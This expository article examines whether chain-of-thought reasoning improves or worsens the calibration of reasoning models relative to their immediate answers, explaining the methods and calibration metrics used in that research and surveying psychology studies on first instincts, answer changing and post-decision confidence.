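# When deliberation helps or hurts the calibration of reasoning models compared with their first answers

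## What are a first answer, a deliberated answer and a calibrated answer?

A reasoning model is a language model given extra training to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. The chain of thought is ordinary text, sometimes thousands of words long, in which the model tries different approaches and checks its steps. A user can usually also make the same model skip the chain of thought and answer at once. The answer it gives at once is its first answer, and the one it gives after a chain of thought is its deliberated answer. Each answer comes with some degree of confidence, and calibration is how well that confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a well-calibrated forecaster puts 70% on each of a hundred answers, about seventy of them are right.

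Deliberated answers are more often right on hard problems, which is why companies build reasoning models. Published results disagree on whether the confidence attached to those answers is also more accurate. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that reasoning models express their confidence more accurately than non-reasoning models. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that reasoning models grow more overconfident as they reason longer. Weighing these results requires knowing what each group compared, because "first answer" and "confidence" both have several meanings in this literature.

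### From question to answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text the model uses for the next step. A chain of thought therefore changes the text from which the model computes its answer. If x is the question, z the chain of thought and y the answer, a first answer comes from the distribution P(y | x) and a deliberated answer from P(y | x, z). The same network computes both distributions and also generates z.

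The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how a model learns to reason at length before answering. Qwen3 is a family of open models used in many of the experiments on this subject. Its developers first trained it on long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, leaving out any problem that an ordinary model could already solve without a chain of thought. They then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes many attempts at a problem, a checker marks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Training on only 3,995 problems for 170 steps raised the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 70.1 to 85.1. This kind of reward depends only on whether the answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026)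 points out that it therefore treats a confident error and a cautious guess alike, so calibration can get worse while accuracy improves.

A later stage of Qwen3's training added a no-thinking mode, making it a "hybrid" model that can answer with or without thinking, using the same weights. Users can also set a thinking budget, which limits the length of the chain. When Qwen3 reaches the limit, the software stops the chain and inserts a sentence to the effect that time is limited and the model must give its solution now. Other companies offer effort levels instead. Mei and colleagues used the low, medium and high settings of OpenAI's o3-mini, and set token limits of roughly the same size for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

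### Four ways to obtain a first answer

Nobody can observe the answer that a reasoning model would have given had it not reasoned. Researchers have to construct it.

One way to get a first answer is to use a separate model that never had the reasoning training. Yoon and colleagues paired reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary chat models built on the same base, for instance QwQ with Qwen2.5-Instruct. The paired models share their size and original training text but differ in all their later training. If the reasoning model is better calibrated, the cause may be its deliberation or some unrelated part of that later training. Yoon and colleagues also told both models to work step by step before answering, so their study compares a long chain of thought with a short one rather than with none.

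Switching a hybrid model to its no-thinking mode removes the first worry, since the weights are now identical. In Qwen3, the software starts the reply with an empty thinking block and the model continues from there. But the model can still reason at length in the reply itself, and the result is hardly a first answer in the everyday sense. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) supplied a thinking block that held little more than a remark that the thinking was finished, and the model still wrote out a full solution before its answer. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME problems. With thinking on, it scored 63% and used about 11,400 tokens per problem. With thinking off, it scored 24% and still used about 4,060, whereas an ordinary chat model of similar size scored 7% and used about 1,730. The paper also had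 another language model judge the no-thinking replies of three Qwen3 models on three benchmarks, and it classified 92% to 100% of them as containing implicit reasoning.

The no-thinking mode also changes from one version of a model to the next. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) studied the source of gains on competition mathematics in three hybrid models that had received further training in no-thinking mode only. They found a direction in the models' internal activations that separates thinking from not thinking, and training had shifted the no-thinking mode along it. Undoing this shift removed 42% to 79% of the accuracy gain in the nine trained versions that had both the shift and a gain. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports the same kind of effect from a different set of interventions and concludes that training can move the boundary between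 the modes. "Thinking off" may therefore mean different amounts of thinking in two releases of the same model. The problem is smaller when the answer format leaves no room for reasoning. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) counts Gemma 4, which can reason, as a non-reasoning model because the experiment let it reply with only a single token.

Researchers can also cut a model's chain of thought short. Yoon and colleagues cut each chain at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100%, and collected an answer and a confidence at every cut. The cut at 0% yields a forced answer. In one of their examples, the answer to a trivia question is the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes. The model gives that answer at every cut, but its confidence rises when the chain recalls a supporting fact, falls when Pericles comes up as an alternative, and rises again when the chain rejects him.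 Sarfati and colleagues forced answers from a forecasting model by supplying an empty thinking block and opening the answer field immediately after it, so the model had no space to write out a solution. Of all these methods, this one probably comes closest to producing a true first answer.

Cutting a model's reasoning short holds the most fixed (the weights, the question and even the particular chain), but the model's training may not have prepared it to answer from that point. Qwen3's developers never explicitly trained it to answer from half-finished reasoning; the ability emerged on its own, and other models may have less of it. In *S1Arena-MM*, a benchmark of decisions about images, video and audio, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that DiffusionGemma's accuracy was more than 13 points lower when they cut its thinking at 128 tokens than when it did no thinking at all. A study that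 uses such an early cut as its first answer will overstate the benefit of deliberation.

A plain cap on total output distorts the results far more. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) limited Qwen3-8B to 256 tokens per problem on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model scored 87.5% without thinking and 18.0% with it. But 98.6% of the thinking replies hit the cap, and the few that finished were all correct. The 18.0% score therefore reflects the cap cutting replies short and is almost no evidence of how well the model reasoned.

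A forced answer may also miss some of what the model has worked out by then. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares forced answers along the chain with probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Where the two disagreed early in the chain on a general-knowledge benchmark, the forced answer was right more often for DeepSeek-R1, but the probe was right more often for GPT-OSS. So forced answers are a fair measure of DeepSeek-R1's early state but a poor measure of GPT-OSS's.

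The last approach compares two confidence estimates for a single answer. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) has the model write down a probability of success, then think and answer, then write a second probability. Since there is only one answer, accuracy is the same for both probabilities, and any difference in calibration must come from the confidence. For the same reason, the design cannot show whether thinking improved the answer. The two probabilities also measure slightly different things, since the first estimates the chance of solving the question and the second estimates the chance that the finished answer is right.

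### Three ways to read confidence

The simplest way to learn how sure a model is of an answer is to ask for its stated confidence, a number or phrase that it writes beside the answer. Mei and colleagues asked for a number between 0 and 100, while Yoon and colleagues offered ten bins, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". This works with any model, including those whose makers don't disclose internal probabilities, but many models use only a small part of the scale. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct placed more than 80% of its answers to trivia questions in the 85% or the 95% bin. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time on one benchmark.

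Where the internal probabilities are open, a researcher can read the answer-token probability instead. For a multiple-choice question one takes the probability that the model assigns to each option's letter and rescales so that the options add up to 1:

$$p(k) = \frac{P(\text{letter}_k \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_j P(\text{letter}_j \mid \text{prompt})}$$

If the letter A has probability 0.42, B has 0.14 and the other letters have almost none, the confidence in A is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.14) = 0.75. Lin and colleagues measured the confidence of 21 models this way, in a single pass with no generated text. For open-ended questions, Sarfati and colleagues took the eight most probable answer strings and rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1.

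With a reasoning model, it is hard to choose when to measure the answer probability. According to *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, this probability is not well defined until the model commits to an answer, and it saturates once the answer is in the text. A model that has just written "so it must be B" will put B in the answer field with a probability near 1, whatever doubts came earlier. The experimenters therefore cut each reasoning chain from a Gemini model at 90% of its length. Accuracy at that point did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full chain, and the probabilities still took intermediate values.

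The remaining method is agreement, the share of answers that match the most common one when the model is asked the same question N times independently. Seven matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.7. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes N times as much computation. It measures how consistently the model gives an answer, and a model can consistently give a wrong one. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example from a story puzzle about where a character would look for a logbook. QwQ-32B wrote a short chain and answered wrongly, with a sampling confidence of 1.000. A smaller DeepSeek model wrote a much longer chain and answered correctly, with a sampling confidence of 0.535. That experiment sampled from points along the chain rather than from the question alone, so its figure isn't exactly agreement as defined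 here, but both measures have this weakness.

These measures of confidence are not interchangeable. Kumaran compared two of them in four models answering without reasoning. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, the answer-token probability identified the right one 62% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. Confidence stated in phrases did so 53% to 65% of the time, which at the low end is little better than chance. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer or withdraw it. A study that uses token probability for first answers and stated confidence for deliberated answers is therefore comparing two measures as well as two kinds of answer.

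### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers n questions. Write pᵢ for its confidence in answer i, and cᵢ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means that, for every level of confidence p,

$$\Pr(c = 1 \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

The crudest departure from this is the overconfidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i$$

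A positive gap means that the model is overconfident on average, but errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, a model might give 0.9 confidence on fifty questions and 0.3 on fifty others, and get thirty right in each half. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the gap is zero even though its confidence is off by 30 points in each half.

Expected calibration error (ECE) catches this. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the distances, weighting each bin b by its number of answers n_b:

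$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The model just described has an ECE of 0.3. This value depends somewhat on how the answers are binned. Mei and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Lin and colleagues use bins with equal numbers of answers, so small differences between ECEs from different papers mean little.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

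$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - c_i)^2$$

The Brier score is useful because a model gets its best expected score by stating the true chance that its answer is right. If that chance is q, the expected score for stating p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest exactly at p = q. Some papers use a version that sums the squared errors over all the answer options. That version ranges from 0 to 2, and on yes-or-no questions it is twice the score given here.

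AUROC, finally, ignores the level of confidence and looks only at the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

A coin would score 0.5. Halving every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged, so a badly calibrated model can still have a high one.

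An example shows why researchers report several measures together. Two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

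Model B gives 0.9 on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 0.3 on the other 50, of which it gets 15 right. Confidence equals accuracy in both bins, so the ECE is again 0. But the Brier score falls to 0.15. The confident half contributes 45 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9² = 4.5 and the doubtful half 15 × 0.7² + 35 × 0.3² = 10.5, for a total of 15 over 100 questions. For AUROC, there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them and ties in 750. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,575 + 375)/2,400, or 0.81. Model B is much more useful for deciding which answers to double-check, even though both models have the same ECE.

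Finlay and colleagues found a result similar to Model A's when they tested training recipes on a 30-billion-parameter model. With one recipe, CoCA-lite, the model reached an ECE of 0.023 on held-out mathematics problems, nearly the best in the comparison, but its AUROC was only 0.508. It answered 82.8% of the problems correctly, so a constant confidence of 0.828 would give a Brier score of 0.142. The model scored 0.143. It had apparently learned its average accuracy but very little about which answers were wrong.

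### When accuracy and calibration part

Deliberation can make a model more accurate but its confidence less trustworthy. Suppose a model gets 60% of its first answers right and gives a confidence of 0.65 on all of them. After deliberating, it gets 70% right and gives a confidence of 0.90 on all of them. Its overconfidence gap has grown from 5 points to 20, and its Brier score has worsened slightly, from 0.2425 to 0.25.

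When a model gives the same confidence p on every question and has accuracy a, its Brier score splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = a(1-a) + (p-a)^2$$

The first part depends only on how often the model is right. Above 50% accuracy, it shrinks as accuracy rises, here from 0.24 to 0.21. The second part is the square of the overconfidence gap. It grows from 0.0025 to 0.04, which more than offsets the drop in the first part. If the model had given a confidence of 0.70 after thinking, its score would have been 0.21. A deliberated answer can also get a better Brier score only because it is right more often, even if the model's confidence is no better calibrated.

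Something like the first pattern occurs in practice. Lin and colleagues ran 13 models with thinking budgets of up to 2,048 tokens per question. Accuracy rose with larger budgets in the models they followed closely, but thinking worsened the Brier score of 10 of the 13 models on images and 12 on video. They read confidence from the answer token after the chain of thought, where the saturation described above sets in, so some of the worsening may come from how they measured confidence. The opposite also happens. On one set of factual questions, Yoon and colleagues found that a reasoning model, GLM-Z1, was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%) but better calibrated (an ECE of 0.209 against 0.246).

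## When do people's second thoughts improve on their first answers?

Psychologists have compared people's first answers with their deliberated ones for decades. They have one advantage over researchers who study reasoning models, because a person can say the first thing that comes to mind. But it is hard to make sure that the person hasn't already thought about the question.

Much of this research tests the theory that deliberation corrects intuition. In this theory, an intuitive answer comes to mind quickly, and on some problems it is wrong. Only people who then think slowly and with effort replace it with the right one. The standard example is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. According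 to the theory, people who say 5 cents first thought of 10 cents and then caught the mistake.

### Asking the same question twice

In 2011, Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook studied this sequence directly with the two-response method, in which participants give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the same problem again and take as long as they like over a final answer. People spent little time on the second round and hardly ever changed their answer. This is a problem for the corrective view, because if people rarely change their answers, those who end up right were probably right from the start. But Bago and De Neys pointed out in *Fast logic?* (2017) that some participants may have ignored the instruction and reasoned their way to the first answer. Earlier studies had tried setting a deadline, but the problems took so long to read that the limit had to be 12 seconds, which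 was too long to rule this out.

Bago and De Neys shortened the problems and asked a separate group of people only to read them and click on any answer. This took just under three seconds on average, so they set the deadline for first answers at three seconds. To add a memory load, they showed participants four dots in a three-by-three grid before each problem and asked them to remember the pattern until they had answered. Remembering the dots takes up working memory, which deliberation needs. Four experiments with 419 people in all used instructions alone, the deadline, the load, and both together. The researchers threw out every trial on which someone missed the deadline or misremembered the dots.

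The important problems were those with a tempting wrong answer. In one type, a group contains 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and one member is described as "strong". The stereotype suggests a boxer, but "engineer" counts as the right answer because engineers vastly outnumber boxers. The other type is a syllogism with a misleading conclusion, such as "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers." Here the conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises.

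With two answers to each problem there are four possible outcomes. An answer can be right both times (right-right), corrected (wrong-right), spoiled (right-wrong) or wrong both times (wrong-wrong). Averaged over the four experiments, Bago and De Neys found these shares:

| Problem type | Right-right | Wrong-right | Right-wrong | Wrong-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates (engineers and boxers) | 30.0% | 10.1% | 3.2% | 56.7% |
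| Syllogisms | 42.3% | 6.0% | 3.6% | 48.1% |

Most people in this table gave the tempting answer and kept it, and a few corrected it, which fits the corrective view. But that view also implies that most right final answers should be corrections, and 75% of them on the base-rate problems and 88% on the syllogisms had been right the first time. The deadline and the load also didn't reduce the share of answers that were right both times, which on syllogisms was 35% with instructions alone and 50% with both constraints.

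Each problem had only two options, so guessing would get about half of the first answers right. To check whether people were guessing, Bago and De Neys used control problems in which the tempting answer is also the right one. People were right on both their first and final answers on 91% of the control base-rate problems and 73% of the control syllogisms, far more often than on the misleading versions. People who guess would do equally well on both versions. Individuals also tended to show the same outcome from one problem to the next.

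The same pattern appears on the bat-and-ball problem. In seven studies reported in *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) found that many people who solved it after deliberation had already solved it under time pressure and cognitive load. They suggest that such people use deliberation to verify an answer they already have.

### From four outcomes to a net gain

A high share of right-right answers doesn't mean that deliberation is useless. Take an invented example in which people answer 100 questions twice. Fifty answers are right both times, 20 go from wrong to right, 5 go from right to wrong and 25 stay wrong. First answers are then right 50 + 5 = 55 times and final answers 50 + 20 = 70 times. The net gain is always the share of corrected answers minus the share of spoiled ones:

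$$\text{final accuracy} - \text{first accuracy} = \text{wrong-right} - \text{right-wrong}$$

In this example, deliberation raises accuracy by 20 − 5 = 15 points. That is a sizable gain, even though 50 of the 70 right final answers (71%) were right from the start. In Bago and De Neys's data, the same subtraction gives small gains of 6.9 points on base-rate problems and 2.4 on syllogisms.

The example also shows that deliberation has less room to help when more first answers are right. It fixed 20 of the 45 wrong answers (44%) and spoiled 5 of the 55 right ones (9%). If those rates stayed the same on an easier set of questions, with 90 right first answers out of 100, deliberation would fix about four answers and spoil about eight, and people would do better to keep their first answers. In practice the rates don't stay the same. On Bago and De Neys's easy base-rate problems, about 93% of first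 answers were right, and corrections still outnumbered spoiled answers, at 4.5% of trials against 1.9%. People apparently keep most of their right answers when nothing seems wrong with them.

How much deliberation seems to help also depends on how much the experiment impairs the first answer. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* tested two versions of the two-response method against control groups. In both versions, final answers contained fewer errors than the rushed first ones. But compared with the control group's answers, final answers had about as many errors in one version and more in the other. Some of the apparent benefit of second thoughts is therefore recovery from time pressure.

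### How intuitive are the right first answers?

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, concludes from this research that intuition can often produce the answers that psychologists had credited to deliberation. He also cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which restricting deliberation on a wide range of classic problems lowered accuracy from 62% to 52%. People still got more than half of the answers right without much deliberation.

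De Neys concedes that nobody can rule out some deliberation in those first answers. The theory doesn't specify how quick thinking must be to count as intuitive, so a defender of the corrective view can always say that the deadline was too long. This makes the dispute about intuition hard to settle, but it matters less for the practical question of whether more time helps.

People may also get the right first answer without using the relevant rule. *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* suggests that a sizeable fraction of people who do well on base-rate problems rely on statistically irrelevant information. For example, someone might choose the engineers merely because 995 is a striking number. Byrd, who has published transcripts of people thinking aloud, leaves open whether people who answer the bat-and-ball problem correctly without reflecting solve the equation or use a shortcut.

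The most informative evidence on where right first answers come from is in *Do we de-bias ourselves?* (Raoelison and De Neys, 2019), an experiment in which 62 people answered 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem without feedback. Thirty-eight gave mostly wrong first and final answers throughout. Another ten started out wrong and then worked out the solution, usually in a single trial where their first answer was wrong and their final one right. After that, their first answers were mostly right too. The remaining 14 gave a right final answer to the first problem, but only five of them had a right first answer to it.

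Of the 24 people who came to solve these problems, 19 seem to have needed deliberation at least once. A correct intuition can result from earlier deliberation, perhaps a minute ago or in a school algebra class. This supports part of the view that deliberation corrects wrong intuitions. Averaging over many similar problems will understate the importance of deliberation, because one correction is followed by a long run of problems on which both the first and second answers are right.

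### Changed answers in examinations

Exams provide much more evidence, because students review their papers and sometimes change an answer. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues report that about three in four students believe changing answers will lower their scores. In a survey of faculty at Texas A&M University, 55% agreed and 16% thought changes would help.

Exam records show that changing an answer helps more often than it hurts. Wirtz and colleagues describe an analysis of 3,291 changes made by 1,561 psychology students on midterm exams at the University of Illinois. Of these changes, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong and 23% from one wrong answer to another, so helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by about two to one. None of the 33 earlier studies in one review found that test takers did worse because of their changes. *Pathology program directors beliefs on changing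 answers and literature review* (Procop, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis with a higher ratio, 57% helpful changes to 21% harmful.

The advantage is smaller, but still present, in professional examinations with well-prepared candidates. Ouyang, Harik and colleagues examined the records of 27,830 people taking an exam that doctors must pass for a US licence (*Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination*, 2019). In a block of 40 to 45 questions, the average candidate went back to 16 and changed 1.4 answers. Candidates made an average of 0.59 changes from wrong to right and 0.40 from right to wrong, a ratio of about 1.5. The net gain was about a fifth of a question, or 0.4 percentage points. Among those who changed any answers, 45% raised their score and 28% lowered it.

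These ratios describe only the answers that people chose to change. In the Illinois exams, just 25% of the answers that students changed had originally been right. The students had picked out an unusually bad set of answers, so it's no surprise that replacing them helped. This doesn't mean they should have changed more answers at random.

Wirtz and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by giving participants part of the SAT or GRE, two American admissions tests. Participants who were unsure could mark two answers and say which had been their first instinct. Those who stuck with their first instinct were wrong more often than those who switched. Couchman and colleagues (2016), in *The instinct fallacy*, also looked at answers that students had kept. In their two studies of real exams, students noted how sure they were of each answer, and both revising and sticking led to more right answers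 than wrong ones. However, according to The Conversation's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam?*, answers that students in the first study marked as guesses but kept were wrong more than half the time. This supports changing only the answers one doubts, rather than a general rule in favour of second thoughts.

Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005), in *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy*, attribute people's persistent belief in first instincts to regret. Changing a right answer to a wrong one hurts more than failing to change a wrong one, so people remember it better. In one experiment that Wirtz and colleagues describe, participants watched a contestant in a mock quiz show who either always stuck with a first instinct or always switched. Both strategies produced the same number of right answers, but participants remembered sticking as more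 helpful.

The time people spend changing an answer might help distinguish good changes from bad ones, but the evidence conflicts. Procop and colleagues cite a study of an anatomy course in which a single change from wrong to right took 45 seconds on average, while a change from right to wrong took just over two minutes. In the much larger medical exam, Ouyang and colleagues found 44.0 seconds for changes from wrong to right and 46.4 for changes from right to wrong. The large difference may be specific to the anatomy course.

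### Does thinking ever make the answer worse?

In the best-known experiment on the harm of deliberation, Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate strawberry jams and compared the ratings with those of experts. The jams differed widely in quality. According to JoVE, a publisher of video guides to experiments, they ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45 in *Consumer Reports*, a product-testing magazine. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who simply rated the jams. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every attribute of every course, and both groups moved away from expert opinion.

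Wilson and Schooler argue that giving reasons draws people's attention to poor criteria. It may be easier to say that a jam is lumpy than to say what is good about its flavour, so people give lumpiness too much weight. JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making* gives a similar explanation, that introspection probably led people to focus on salient but irrelevant features. Rating every attribute impairs judgment in a different way, by making the options look more alike.

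The jam study had only 49 students. Agreement with experts is also a doubtful measure of being right about jam, because a student who enjoys the brand ranked 44th hasn't made an error. Expert opinion is a better standard in the course experiment, because experts may know things about a course that a student would come to care about later.

The harm also seems to depend on the person and the task. Mind Hacks' *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013) reports that giving reasons doesn't distort experts' feelings in the same way, presumably because experts have the vocabulary for what they notice. In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons made participants worse at predicting how much people would like advertisements, an intuitive task, but better at estimating quantities, an analytical one.

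In 2006, Dijksterhuis and colleagues argued that people make better complex decisions when they stop thinking about them. Their reasoning, as Scientific American's *Big decision head or gut hmm* explains it, was that conscious thought has limited capacity, so its quality falls as a decision gets more complex, whereas unconscious thought has no such limit. Dijksterhuis defined unconscious thought as task-relevant processes "that take place outside conscious awareness", as quoted in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*. In a typical experiment, people read a long list of facts about several cars or apartments, then either think about the choice for a few minutes or work on an unrelated puzzle. Researchers then compare how often each group picks the option with the most good features.

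Later research has not supported the claim. In 2015, Nieuwenstein and colleagues ran a replication with 399 participants, under conditions that were supposed to be ideal for the effect, and found no advantage for distraction. They also found, in a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, that the positive results came from studies with small samples, which are the most likely to produce a large effect by chance. They concluded that there is no reliable evidence that people choose better after a period of distraction than after a period of deliberation.

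Even if the effect had been real, it would have been little evidence in favour of first answers, because the experiments compared two ways of spending a delay. The distracted participants had the same few minutes before choosing as everyone else.

### What a useful second thought requires

To improve on a first answer, people must notice that something is wrong with it. *Instinct vs Reason* proposes that a first answer comes with a feeling of rightness, which determines whether a person thinks any further. If so, a wrong answer that feels right will get no second thought. General warnings do little to help. The blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2023) describes experiments by Meyer and Frederick in which 13% of an unwarned group solved the bat-and-ball problem, compared with 23% of people told to be careful because many miss it. Across their other studies and wordings, the effect of a warning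 ranged from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 17.

People often fail to correct their mistakes even when told which answers are wrong. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, people averaged 2.7 right answers on eight problems with tempting wrong answers. The experimenters then told them which answers were wrong and let them try again. The average rose to 3.9, which means people corrected fewer than a quarter of their errors. For most of the rest, they probably lacked a method for finding the right answer or couldn't carry it out.

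People who know the method may not need the extra time. In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found that cognitive capacity correlated at 0.44 with right first answers but only at 0.22 with corrections. Deliberation should therefore help most when someone knows a rule that applies but hasn't used it often enough for the answer to come at once. The ten late solvers in the bat-and-ball experiment were in that position for about one trial each. The medical exam results also fit this explanation loosely. Strong candidates made 1.58 helpful changes for each harmful one, compared with 1.28 for weak candidates, so knowledge still helped when their first answer was wrong.

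People also have to be able to state the rule and follow it correctly. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* describes the choice as a trade-off between the bias in an intuitive answer and the errors people make in analysis, which become more likely as the analysis gets more complex. In the bat-and-ball problem, the intuitive answer is badly biased and the analysis is short. Anyone who assumes the ball costs 10 cents and adds up the prices will find the mistake. A student who has listed five reasons for preferring a jam has no similar way to check the answer.

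## Does thinking longer make people's confidence more accurate or only higher?

Most people in two-response experiments keep their first answer, so further thought mainly changes how sure they are of it. Findings about this change seem to conflict. In some experiments, people become more confident without getting more answers right. In others, extra time makes them better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

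### More confidence without more accuracy

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, from undergraduates to practising clinical psychologists, one man's life history in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and said how sure they were. Between the first instalment and the last, their accuracy rose from 26% to 28% (guessing would have scored 20%), while their mean confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Their overconfidence therefore grew from 7 percentage points to 25. Miller, Spengler and Spengler (2015) write in *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* that scholars of clinical judgment almost universally advise clinicians to temper their confidence.

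Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found a similar pattern in three studies, with people's confidence increasing more than their accuracy as they received more relevant information. In one study, described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), college football experts predicted the results of games. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for their limited ability to use additional information. Someone who can weigh only a few facts at once may gain very little from six more, but still feel better informed.

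Extra information can even make predictions worse. In a betting experiment reported in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans earned less money when they knew the teams' names, but still believed the names helped them. However, when people estimate an unknown quantity by giving a range that should contain it, more information can reduce overconfidence by leading them to give wider ranges and make better predictions.

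Extra time can also raise confidence without any new facts. When people judge syllogisms once quickly and again after deliberation, they are more confident the second time, although their accuracy changes little. They are also more confident when a conclusion is believable or unbelievable than when it is neutral, although believability doesn't affect whether the conclusion follows. One explanation is that people decide quickly and then use the remaining time to justify the decision. *Confidence judgments in syllogistic reasoning* (Bajšanski, Žauhar and Valerjev, 2019) found a low correlation between confidence and accuracy in two experiments, one in which participants evaluated 24 syllogisms and another in which they drew their own conclusions from 64 pairs of premises.

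### Evidence that arrives after the choice

*Dynamics of postdecisional processing of confidence* (Yu, Pleskac and Zeigenfuse, 2015) reports the opposite finding from three studies that varied the time between a choice and the confidence rating. A longer delay improved resolution, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and can be measured with AUROC. Resolution improved because people lost confidence in their wrong answers as the delay grew, while their confidence in right answers stayed about the same.

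Their explanation builds on two-stage dynamic signal detection, a model that Pleskac and Busemeyer published in 2010. Suppose someone has to say whether a cloud of dots on a screen is drifting left or right. Each moment brings a noisy impression of the movement, and the brain keeps a running total, adding for rightward impressions and subtracting for leftward ones. The person answers "right" when the total reaches +10 and "left" when it reaches −10, in arbitrary units.

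Suppose the dots are moving right and each second adds 2 to the total on average. The total will usually reach +10 first, but sometimes a run of misleading impressions takes it to −10 and the person answers "left". At that moment the person can't detect the error from the total, because it is 10 units toward the chosen side whether the choice is right or wrong.

But the total keeps changing after the choice. Two seconds later, it will average +14 if the person answered "right" and −6 if they answered "left". In the model, confidence depends on how far the total then lies on the chosen side. That distance averages 14 for the correct answer and 6 for the wrong one, so the person is now less confident after an error than after a correct answer. If the total crosses zero, the person may want to change the answer.

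In general, let θ be the threshold for choosing, δ the average evidence per second and τ the time since the choice. The average support for the chosen answer is then

$$\text{support} = \begin{cases} \theta + \delta\tau & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \theta - \delta\tau & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The distance between the two averages is 2δτ. Random noise also builds up, but more slowly: if σ is its size after one second, the spread after τ seconds is σ√τ. The separation between right and wrong answers, measured in units of the noise, is therefore

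$$\frac{2\delta\tau}{\sigma\sqrt{\tau}} = \frac{2\delta\sqrt{\tau}}{\sigma}$$

Waiting four times as long doubles it.

Yu and colleagues' results did not match this simple version's prediction that confidence in right answers rises as much as confidence in errors falls. They concluded that evidence accumulates more slowly after a choice than before it. They also fitted a form of decay in which evidence that supports the current total has less and less effect on confidence, while evidence against it has more and more.

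Moran, Teodorescu and Usher (2015), in *Post choice information integration as a causal determinant of confidence*, tested the central idea in three experiments by changing whether people could see the stimulus after they chose. They found that this affected resolution. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between delay and resolution, because the experimenters controlled the new evidence directly.

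Other evidence for the model has held up less well. Several researchers had observed that people give high confidence ratings faster than low ones, and took this as a sign that evidence accumulates after the choice. Chen and Rahnev (2023), in *Confidence response times*, re-examined three large datasets (201, 443 and 75 participants) and found that people were fastest at giving whichever rating they used most. Those who mostly gave the lowest rating were fastest when their confidence was low. This undermines versions of the model that require high confidence ratings to be fast, but it does not call into question the effect of delay on resolution.

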